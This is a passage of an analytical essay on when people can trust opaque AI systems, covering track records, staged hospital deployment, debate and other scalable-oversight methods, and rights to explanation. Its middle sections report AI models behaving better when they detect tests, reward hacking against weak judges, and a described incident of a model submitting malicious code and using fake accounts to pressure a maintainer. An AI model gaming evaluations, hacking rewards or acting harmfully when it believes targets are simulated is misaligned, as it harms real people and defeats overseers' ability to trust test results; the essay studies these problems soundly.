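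Duede contrasts this with other things scientists rely on. A thermometer works through physical processes that scientists understand. A physicist can accept a theorem because of a mathematician's reputation, but an expert has to be able to check the proof. Neither kind of justification is available for an opaque model. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, and suggests experiments on the models themselves may provide a new kind of justification.

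The argument about equally good models seems right, and it is a reason for each hospital to test, on site, the particular model it will use. The argument about unusual cases is weaker. If testers choose patients at random from those the system will treat, unusual patients will turn up in their usual proportion, and the 3/n limit will hold however many kinds of unusual patient there are. But the limit applies to future patients only if they come from the same population, which no record of past patients can establish. Doctors could extend aspirin's record to new patients because they knew the tablets stayed the same and that human bodies work in similar ways. A hospital needs comparable knowledge about its system. It might need to know only which inputs the system uses and which changes tend to make it less reliable, which is much less than understanding each recommendation.

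### Rare but serious errors

The 3/n limit applies to how often a system fails, but some failures are much worse than others. Paul Humphreys argued that one very serious error can be enough to stop calling a system reliable, even if it hardly changes the system's average. He called such errors statistically insignificant but serious. For example, a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspect might then place an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

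Durán defends track records against this objection, as part of a defence of computational reliabilism, with a different answer for each kind of error:

- The error may be a fluke. Engineers should run the program again under similar conditions, and if it makes the same error, they should treat the fault as systematic.
- Conditions may have changed, as they did with masks. People should then suspend their judgement that the system is reliable until the old conditions return or somebody fixes it.
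- People may have judged the system by the wrong evidence. If better evidence becomes available and undermines their confidence, they have to accept it.
- Nobody may have thought to check for the problem, as with the pets' prescriptions. Experts then have to debate the output, and their conclusion can override the earlier evidence.

Durán admits these conditions probably don't cover every case, but suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory could provide.

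The test for flukes works less well for systems that can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the hospital's system recommends a fatal drug 1% of the time when given a particular chart. If the engineers see this error and run the chart twice more, there is a 98% chance that neither run will repeat it. They may conclude that the error was a fluke, although the system will keep making it at the same rate.

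How much this kind of inconsistency matters depends on how people use the system. For a patient who receives one recommendation, the chance that it is good equals the system's average success rate. An AI agent working on a long task may have to get similar decisions right hundreds of times, and one mistake can spoil the task. The doctor can easily find unstable recommendations by running the system several times. But a system can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between runs is much better evidence that a recommendation is stable than that it is right.

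Durán's conditions also leave out how serious an error has to be before it outweighs a good average. Suppose that the system chooses the worse treatment for 15% of patients and doctors for 20%, so relying on it avoids 0.05 ordinary mistakes per patient. After n cases without a disaster, the system might still cause up to 3/n disasters per patient. If each disaster is S times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the system is still the better choice when

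0.05 > (3 / n) × S, or n > 60 × S

This assumes that doctors never cause such disasters themselves. If they do, a shorter record is enough.

| How many times as bad a disaster is as an ordinary mistake | Cases needed without a disaster |
|---|---|
| 10 | 600 |
| 100 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 million |

Humphreys is therefore right that the number of errors isn't enough to judge a system by. But a system that makes one serious error can still be worth using if its other decisions do enough good to outweigh that error.

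### When the system can recognise a test

All this arithmetic assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. That assumption is safe for a program that only reads scans, but less safe for advanced language models, which often detect signs that someone is testing them.

If a model identifies 90% of its test cases as likely tests, in the worst case it would behave well in all of them for that reason, and only the other 10% would be informative. Ten thousand clean tests would then provide only as much evidence as 1,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 3,333 to 1 in 333. But a model can identify a likely test without changing its behavior.

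Early evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task on which they often cheated, then added a line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

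Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the audited model made. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can say how much to discount good results.

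Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real.

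Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. An improving record fits both explanations, but only better training would do much to reassure someone about to use the model.

Results from real use would avoid some of this uncertainty, if somebody notices the failures. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

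A model may also have a clean record only because it lacked the ability to cause some kind of serious harm. A child who has never driven has never caused a car crash, but that isn't evidence of how the child will drive at 18. Similarly, the model's record is little evidence of how a more capable model will behave.

### Building a record in stages

Defenders of track records can reply that human experts have most of these problems too. A surgeon who has done 600 operations without making a particular fatal mistake has shown only that the rate of that mistake is probably below 1 in 200. Doctors know when an examiner is watching, meet diseases they have never treated, and rarely learn how a patient would have done on another treatment, yet patients rely on them. If a hospital refused to use a system that was more accurate than its doctors until the system had shown a failure rate of 1 in a million,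 which no individual doctor has ever shown, its patients would keep getting less accurate advice.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of safety from AI systems but not from people. But people have long experience of how other people fail, and much less of how AI systems do. A surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients, while a flaw in a system that 1,000 hospitals use can harm patients in all of them before anyone notices. Wide use also has advantages, because those hospitals would collect 3 million cases in three years if each treated 1,000 patients a year, and the developer could correct a flaw everywhere at once.

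A hospital can also build a record in stages. At first, doctors don't see the system's recommendations. The hospital compares them with the doctors' choices and looks for recommendations that would have been disastrous. Next, doctors follow the system for treatments they can reverse, such as a blood pressure drug. They follow it on irreversible decisions only after thousands of clean cases, perhaps in one hospital before the rest. At each stage, the hospital risks failures no worse than the existing record can justify. If the worst likely error is 10 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, 600 clean cases are enough in the example above, and the hospital can collect the next 6,000 while the stakes are still low.

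This only works if the early cases resemble the later ones. A good record on blood pressure drugs may be little evidence of how well the system decides when to operate, so the hospital should also run it silently on surgical patients before relying on it for them. After a major update, the hospital should repeat at least some of the tests. A model that can detect a test may also be able to detect that little is at stake, and so behave differently than it would in real use.

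Some uses of an AI system have no low-stakes version in which to test it. A hospital can try a system in one ward before using it more widely, but a government has no comparable way to test a system's advice on whether to launch a nuclear strike. Simulated wars would provide test cases, but the system might recognise them as simulations, and nobody could be sure that a real war would resemble them.

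## Can judgements beyond human ability be checked?

Even a record built in stages needs somebody who can eventually say which decisions were right, and nobody can do that for some of the questions where people might most want an AI system's help. If a government asks whether a pension reform will leave the country better off in 50 years, it has no scored answers to similar questions and no known correct answer to compare the new one with. Asking an expert to mark the answer won't help much if the system's judgement is superhuman, because when the two disagree, the expert may be the one who is wrong.

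The hospital has an easier version of this problem, because a large trial can at least compare its system with doctors on average.

Scalable oversight is research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Its main proposals rely on checks that a weaker judge can make without knowing the right answer, such as spotting a false step or a contradiction. Researchers usually test a proposal on questions that they can mark but the judge can't reliably answer. A good result supports using the method on questions nobody can mark only if the two kinds of question are alike in the ways that affect how well the method works.

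### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. In the hospital case, one copy of the system would defend its recommendation and another would defend the doctor's choice. Developers would reward each copy for winning, so each would have an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

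The hope is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, because the liar has to defend every part of the argument and the opponent needs to find only one error. Suppose a false claim rests on 1,000 smaller facts, one of which is wrong. A judge working alone might have to check all 1,000. In a debate, the honest side asks the liar to divide the claim into ten supporting claims and picks out the one that contains the error. The liar then has to defend that claim by dividing it into ten more. After three rounds, only one fact is left in dispute, such as whether a kidney test was normal on Tuesday, and the judge can look it up.

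Debate works only if the honest side can find the error, the claim divides into parts that someone can check separately, and the judge recognises the error when it appears. Theorists worry about obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but hard to evaluate. A liar might build one so long and tangled that neither side can locate its flaw. The honest side could then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a liar could say the same about a sound argument.

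In a 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges answer questions about the text, and the judges did better still when the debaters were more persuasive. But the debaters may have helped mainly by supplying evidence from the text. Another 2024 experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, also included tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters could, and found smaller and less consistent benefits on them. Those tasks are closer to the hospital case, because the doctor can read the same chart as the system and needs help interpreting it.

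Both teams compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in these experiments did worse with a consultant than with a debate when half of the consultants had to defend the wrong answer. A doctor who reads a single AI system's explanation is in much the same position as a judge with a consultant.

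### Debate experiments since 2024

In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight as games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. For the same gap in strength, debate worked best, but all four worked less well as the stronger system improved.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems are right. The weaker model judged solutions with or without comments from a critic. In three of five pairings, the critic significantly improved the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong ones. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of merely summarising them.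 Further rounds of argument brought no improvement over a single critique.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the condition about checking is plausible and important. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input, but the judge may have no comparable way to check a claim that a pension reform underestimates how people will respond to it.

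Debate has also helped human judges, though not by enough to make them reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main comparison, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The starting scores were low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the general topic. Debate corrected some of those beliefs, but accuracy after debate was still not much better than the 50% expected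 from guessing. Groups using weighted votes reached 65.3%.

Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of similar AI judges discuss their verdicts. Judges who began in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges who began in a wrong minority corrected theirs.

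A debater can also gain votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. The effect in ordinary debates might be smaller, because the researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge. The effects might also cancel out if both sides used tricks equally well, but debate is supposed to give the truth an advantage, and votes won by style weaken that advantage.

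A model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. The most encouraging recent result on this problem comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a weaker judge's verdicts to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with and without a critic. The critic was a copy of the same model, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

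Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With one, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. So debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between learning from a weak judge and learning from an answer key.

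However, in early runs the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer criticisms. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to at most 150 words, which can also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They knew something had gone wrong partly because they had the correct answers. When the answers aren't known, a critic that wins almost every debate might seem to have found many mistakes.

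### Splitting a judgement into parts

People already divide problems that are too big for one person, a method researchers call decomposition. A government could divide the pension question into how many people will be working in 50 years, how much they will earn and how long they will live, and have a different specialist check each part.

Dividing a problem can also make disagreements easier to judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify. This improved the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5%.

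Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, applied decomposition to mathematical proofs, without using Lean or an answer key. Their method has three steps:

1. An AI model splits a proof in two, splits each half again, and continues until the pieces are too small to be worth dividing.
2. It looks for errors in every piece, and in the proof as a whole.
3. It examines each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

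One suspected error is easier to judge than a whole proof. On research-level problems, the same model ranked a bad proof as more suspicious than a good one 68% of the time, but ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. The full method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it.

Proofs divide well because each step depends on identifiable earlier steps. Other judgements can lose their most important content when people divide them. Suppose that the better of two treatments, A and B, depends on a patient's sodium and heartbeat as follows, and that the four groups are equally common:

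| Sodium | Heartbeat | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Regular | B |
| Low | Regular | A |
| Normal | Irregular | A |
| Low | Irregular | B |

A specialist who looks only at sodium will find that A is better for half of the patients with low sodium and half of the others, and so will report that sodium doesn't matter. A heart specialist will say the same about heartbeat. Each report is accurate about its own factor considered alone, but together they leave out everything that determines the right treatment.

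People can examine two factors together. Suppose instead that A is better whenever an odd number of seven factors are present. A doctor who knows six of them can still do no better than chance, and seven is more than people can relate in a single unaided step. Medicine probably has few rules this extreme, since most important factors carry some information by themselves. But doctors already know many of those separate effects, so a system's advantage over them may come largely from interactions between factors. Checking its judgement one factor at a time would then miss those interactions and only confirm what doctors already knew.

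Small mistakes also accumulate. If a judgement has 20 parts and specialists have a 95% chance of being right about each, their chance of being right about all 20 is only 36%, assuming their mistakes are independent. Repeating the checks can help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim passes at most 40% of checks, so its chance of passing ten independent checks is at most about 1 in 10,000. But if the person misunderstands the subject and makes the same mistake every time, ten checks may be little better than one.

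### Looking for contradictions

People can sometimes prove that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.70 that a reform will raise employment and, when asked separately, 0.45 that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15. If the correct probability that employment will rise is p, the two errors are

|0.70 − p| and |0.45 − (1 − p)| = |0.55 − p|

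The answers 0.70 and 0.55 differ by 0.15, so whatever the value of p, at least one is wrong by 0.075 or more, though nobody can tell which. If p is 0.625, halfway between them, both are wrong by exactly 0.075.

In 2023, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proposed using such consistency checks to evaluate superhuman models. They found that even a chess program far stronger than any person sometimes evaluated equivalent positions very differently. The hospital could ask its system separately for the probability that each treatment is better and check whether the probabilities add up to 1.

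Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence about a system's accuracy than failing one. A system that gives an event a probability of 0.70 and its opposite 0.30 is consistent even if the correct probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. A system that gives every event a probability of 0.50 will always pass this test, even though its forecasts are uninformative. More varied checks catch more errors, but a system's forecasts can all fit together and still be wrong, for example if it wrongly assumes that people won't retire later when the pension age rises.

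Training a model to be consistent can make it less accurate. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey methods that include rewarding a model when its answers to the same question agree. They warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors as it relies less on independent evidence. If a model gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten, rewarding the majority answer may teach it to give that answer every time.

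### Training on questions people can answer

People could also train a system on questions whose answers they can check and hope it does equally well on the rest. Whether this works depends on how the system generalises, meaning how it behaves in cases unlike those it learned from.

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a stronger model learns from a weaker teacher's imperfect answers and outperforms the teacher. Suppose a tired doctor labels X-rays for fractures and is right about 80% of the time. If a model can already distinguish fractures from healthy bone, learning to report them may be easier than learning to reproduce the doctor's scattered mistakes. The model could then be right 90% of the time, although nobody gave it a fully correct set of labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found this effect when they trained stronger language models on weaker models' labels, though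 the stronger models generally did worse than they would have if trained on correct labels.

The effect is less likely to help when the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. If the doctor always misses hairline fractures, the model can learn to miss them too, and doing so will improve its score against the doctor's labels. People's mistakes about pensions or wars probably also tend to follow a pattern, because experts often share the same wrong assumptions. A very capable model may be very good at learning those assumptions.

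This leads to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In a well-known example that researchers at the Alignment Research Center published in 2021, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. They train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" and mark its answers by looking at the camera's picture. Two strategies earn the same score as long as the picture is accurate:

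- Report whether the diamond is there.
- Report whether a person looking at the picture would believe that the diamond is there.

If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the truthful strategy gives the answer "no" to the question of whether the diamond is still there, and the other strategy gives "yes". If this happens during training and nobody notices, the people marking the answers will reward "yes" and train the model to say what they believe.

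Better cameras would help against this thief, but not against one who can fool those too. A hospital can give its markers more tests and more time, but a system that has learned to predict its markers' judgements may learn to predict the better-informed judgements as well. The problem can arise whenever training can't distinguish the truth from what people believe, even without any intent to deceive. Wrong answers that persuade people to approve them are a milder form of the same problem, because a more careful marker could have found the mistake.

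### Work that takes as long to check as to do

Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, discusses how people could judge AI systems on open-ended work that is extremely hard to check, such as conceptual research or high-level strategy.

Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is that checking such work often isn't much easier than doing it. If an AI system completes the equivalent of several years of messy conceptual research, checking it may take people many months or even years, because they have to absorb so much of the context. Length by itself is a smaller problem, since a trial project could last a fifth as long as the real one. Better tools could speed up checking, but Greenblatt isn't sure they could make it much faster in every important field.

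In subjects such as philosophy, people may not reach highly accurate judgements even with more effort. If developers train a system on people's judgements, or keep adjusting it until people like the results, the system may therefore imitate those judgements, including their mistakes.

Greenblatt suggests measuring how much this happens by deliberately weakening the supervision during training. Developers could train one version of a system with hurried markers and short tasks, train others with better markers and longer tasks, and then test every version with the best checks available. If the version with hurried markers does nearly as well as the others, the quality of the marking matters less than people might fear. If it does much worse, even the best human markers may not be good enough for harder work. Ideally, the results would form a curve that developers could extend to tasks nobody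 can check, though Greenblatt doesn't expect results that tidy.

Developers could also test a system in fields that people have already explored. They could leave a body of research, such as work on string theory, out of its training data and see whether it makes similar progress by itself. Some research groups have unpublished conceptual work that no model has seen. A system that rediscovered or improved on that work would show a skill that is otherwise hard to test.

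These ideas seem better than relying on an expert's impression of the final product, but they are still tests of generalisation, so someone has to judge whether string theory is enough like the problem at hand. Greenblatt also sets aside systems that deliberately game their tests, and says these tests probably wouldn't hold up against them.

### More answers than experts can read

Even when experts could check an answer, they may not have time to check all of them. Nie and colleagues give a formula for how many AI-written solutions experts must read for each valid one they find:

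1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p × k)

Here p is the share of solutions that are valid, r the share of invalid ones that an AI filter removes first, and k the share of valid ones it keeps. Suppose p is 1% and k is 95%. On research-level problems, having one model vote several times on each whole solution removed about 36% of the invalid ones, so experts would read about 68 solutions for each valid one. Splitting the solutions and checking suspected errors removed 58%, which would reduce the number to about 45. Across all the benchmarks, this method cut the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by 46% on average. That is a large reduction, but experts would still spend most of their time on invalid solutions.

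The saving may not last if AI systems keep producing more. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers institutions that have to review whatever people submit, such as patent offices and scientific journals. If the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, and reviewers' capacity doesn't otherwise grow, doubling the capacity delays the point of overload by only

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

Naito would therefore limit how much work reaches reviewers. The argument is theoretical, and Naito says it doesn't apply to a hospital with a fixed medical staff, because the number of patients limits the number of diagnoses to review.

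Better AI systems can also make reviewers less careful. Naito cites earlier research to argue that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a larger share of them. In an invented example, a hospital's system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch 80, leaving 20. A better system makes only 10, but the reviewers have stopped expecting errors and catch 3, leaving 7. Each decision is now safer, but if the hospital uses the better system for 5,000 decisions, 35 errors get through instead of 20. The hospital will also have caught only 15 errors instead of 80, so anyone judging by its records may overestimate the improvement.

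The obvious answer is to have one AI system check another, but people have to measure the checker's own error rates first. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use this formula to correct for a checker's mistakes:

share of answers that are right = (a − f) / (s − f)

where a is the share of all answers that the checker accepts, s the share of right answers it accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a checker accepts 80% of all answers, 90% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones, then (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 80% of the answers are right.

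To find s and f, people have to mark a sample of answers themselves. Choi and colleagues calculated whether this would take less human work than marking a random sample of the first system's answers. It would in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on one set of questions, and in none on a harder set that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a checker that accepted every answer would have done almost as well. Using Claude Sonnet 5 would have required about four times as many human marks as checking GPT-5.5 directly.

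This calculation covers only the effort needed to estimate a system's overall accuracy. An AI checker can still be worth using to find particular mistakes, as Nie and colleagues' method does. But when nobody can mark any of the answers, nobody can measure s and f, so people have to take the checker's accuracy on trust too.

### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks growing?

All these methods would matter less if AI systems that did well on checkable tasks were reliably good at tasks people can't check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on tasks with easily verified results and their performance on open-ended tasks. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

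There is good reason to expect models to be worse at choosing a research direction than at programming or mathematics. Developers can train a model on millions of programming and mathematics problems because a computer can mark the answers. They can't do that for research directions, where success is hard to define and may take years to show.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI models by the nonprofit METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer could score. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

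*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions made from 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the correct method behind an advance from four options 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49.1% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

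This result may exaggerate how bad models are at forecasting. GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on advances published before its training data ended, so its trouble wasn't only with predicting the future. Many of the questions were also very narrow. One asked whether a study would show that certain drugs strengthened the pain relief from opioids in mice without increasing specific side effects. A model could have good judgement about where pharmacology is heading and still fail to predict that result. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models.

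The evidence for a gap is fairly good, but the evidence that it is growing is much weaker. To show growth, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to a series of models and mark them by the same standard. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve. Wu and colleagues' results offer a hint. GPT-5.4 was much better at choosing the right method than the older GPT-4o, which did so 53.0% of the time, but both were close to 50% at predicting whether an advance would happen. However, anyone can eventually check those predictions, so they are only a rough substitute for open-ended work.

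The gap may exist mainly because, for the mathematical proofs of 2026, a computer could check which of the models' ideas worked. Those proofs also needed new ideas, so creativity as such doesn't seem to explain the gap.

If people are still better than AI systems at open-ended work, they can mark the systems' work and test methods such as debate by comparing their results with experts' verdicts. This will get harder as the systems improve. A system that becomes better than its markers will sometimes lose marks for correct answers, so its scores may level off or even fall while its judgement continues to improve. The markers could not easily tell from these scores whether the system was still improving or had stopped.

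## What is owed to the people a decision affects

A person affected by a system's decision may have a complaint even if the decision is right. A court that convicts a guilty person after a secret trial reaches the right verdict but wrongs the defendant, who never heard the charge or had a chance to answer it. Likewise, the doctor in the hospital case may be justified in believing that the recommended treatment is better, but not in giving it to this patient. A bank that uses an AI system to refuse a loan may also wrong the applicant, even if the refusal is correct.

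### Believing and acting

Durán and Jongsma defend reliance on opaque medical AI, but they accept that computational reliabilism, which can justify a doctor's belief in a result, can't by itself justify acting on it, partly because patients want different things. A system that ranks treatments by how long they extend life may not suit a patient who would rather suffer less. They think the fault there would lie in offering only one option, not in the system's opacity. They want systems to rank several suitable treatments, and doctors or the system to add the risks and side effects.

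Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, doubt that belief and action can be neatly separated in medicine. Even a diagnosis can depend on someone's idea of a healthy or normal body. A recommendation for chemotherapy may reflect a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and if the system is opaque, neither the doctor nor the patient can find that judgement and question it. Véliz and colleagues think this may undermine informed consent. They also point out that how an algorithm works depends on people, unlike how aspirin works, which is a fact of nature.

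Ranking several treatments doesn't fully answer this objection, because a ranking already weighs one benefit against another. Suppose one drug gives patients 14 more months on average, with severe nausea, and another gives 11 months with hardly any. A system that ranks by survival puts the first drug on top. If it reports survival and nausea separately, the patient can weigh them, even if nobody understands how the system produced either estimate. The patient needs to know what the system is designed to achieve more than how it works.

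Andrea Ferrario's reply to Durán and Jongsma proposes something similar, called design publicity. Developers would disclose a system's goals and values, how they built these into the design, how well the system performs, and how its results change after retraining. A patient with a suspicious mole might see how earlier versions of the software had classified it. Andrew Smart and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that reliability isn't enough when the use of a model needs moral justification. They want a moral "wrapper" of robust human procedures around the model's outputs.

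In their response to commentaries on their article, Durán and Jongsma agree that it is still an open question how much weight such systems should have in treatment decisions. They also say that doctors are responsible for preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards, and should watch for a decline in their own skills. But they deny that any of this requires making the algorithm's inner workings visible. Whether they are right depends on why people are owed reasons.

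### Contesting mistakes and making plans

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that control important goods such as credit. She bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your interests to decision-makers, adjust your behaviour to their rules, and challenge their mistakes. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things because nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court.

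People may need an explanation of a decision to recognize that it was unfair, though critics might say that evidence of unfairness is enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. Someone who learns that they were rejected for a job because of a poor credit score may not know that the employer treated the score as a sign of untrustworthiness, or that the score is doubtful evidence of it.

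This argument works well for a refused loan. If the bank explains that the applicant's debts were too high, the applicant may notice that the bank counted a debt they had already repaid. If the figure is right, they know what to change before applying again.

It works less well in the hospital case. A patient who hears that the recommendation depended on a drug she no longer takes can correct the mistake. But she usually can't qualify for a better treatment by changing her behaviour. To plan her life, she needs to know her prognosis and the likely side effects rather than how the system weighed her sodium level.

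Patients may also be unable to tell that a mistake has happened. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that learns to expect severe cancers in a district with a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the system still expects them, and some people have unnecessary surgery. They recover and see no reason to complain. An explanation that mentioned the postcode might make someone suspicious, but Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

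### Power over other people

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives when they can't do the same to you. Power threatens freedom and equality even when it is used well, so people have reason to object even to a wise and kind dictator. To be acceptable, power normally has to serve good ends, follow proper procedures and belong to people with the authority to use it. Lazar argues that the last two conditions can't be met in secret. Even if an agency treats like cases alike, citizens don't stand in an equal relationship to it unless they can find out whether it does.

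In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher raised a related worry about algocracy, or rule by algorithm. He argued that public decisions can lose legitimacy when people can neither understand the decision process nor take part in it, even if the results are good.

Lazar thinks explanations are owed mainly to the whole political community, not to each person a decision affects. In Lazar's view, an agency doesn't have to explain every decision, but it has to be able to show, if asked, that the system follows proper rules and uses appropriate evidence, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could understand. Where publishing the rules would help people cheat, the agency can explain them to elected representatives in private.

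Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated system to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly income was A$26,000, so the system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight they claimed benefits, and would demand money back. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct such mistakes even without an explanation of their own case. According to Lazar, this general explanation also showed that the government was applying a rule it had no right to apply.

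Lazar accepts that opacity is easier to tolerate in medicine, because trials can measure a system's accuracy and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, who usually want the same thing they do. The hospital case only partly meets these conditions. A trial can't show that the system is right about this patient, and a hospital short of money might prefer a system that recommends cheaper treatments.

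Loan decisions meet these conditions less well. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and when it refuses a good borrower, it may lose a little profit while the borrower may lose a home. However, Lazar's argument is weaker against a bank than against a government. A company that merely has society's permission to operate must show that it has this permission, but it may not owe people the full procedural standards that a public agency does. Vredenburgh's argument therefore gives the loan applicant a stronger claim than Lazar's, which applies best to courts, tax offices and benefits agencies.

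### Someone who can answer for the outcome

Another argument for explanations is that somebody has to be responsible when a decision goes wrong. Some critics of opaque medical AI fear a responsibility gap, in which a doctor can't fairly be blamed for a result that no doctor could have understood. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners without being able to explain everything that happens inside them.

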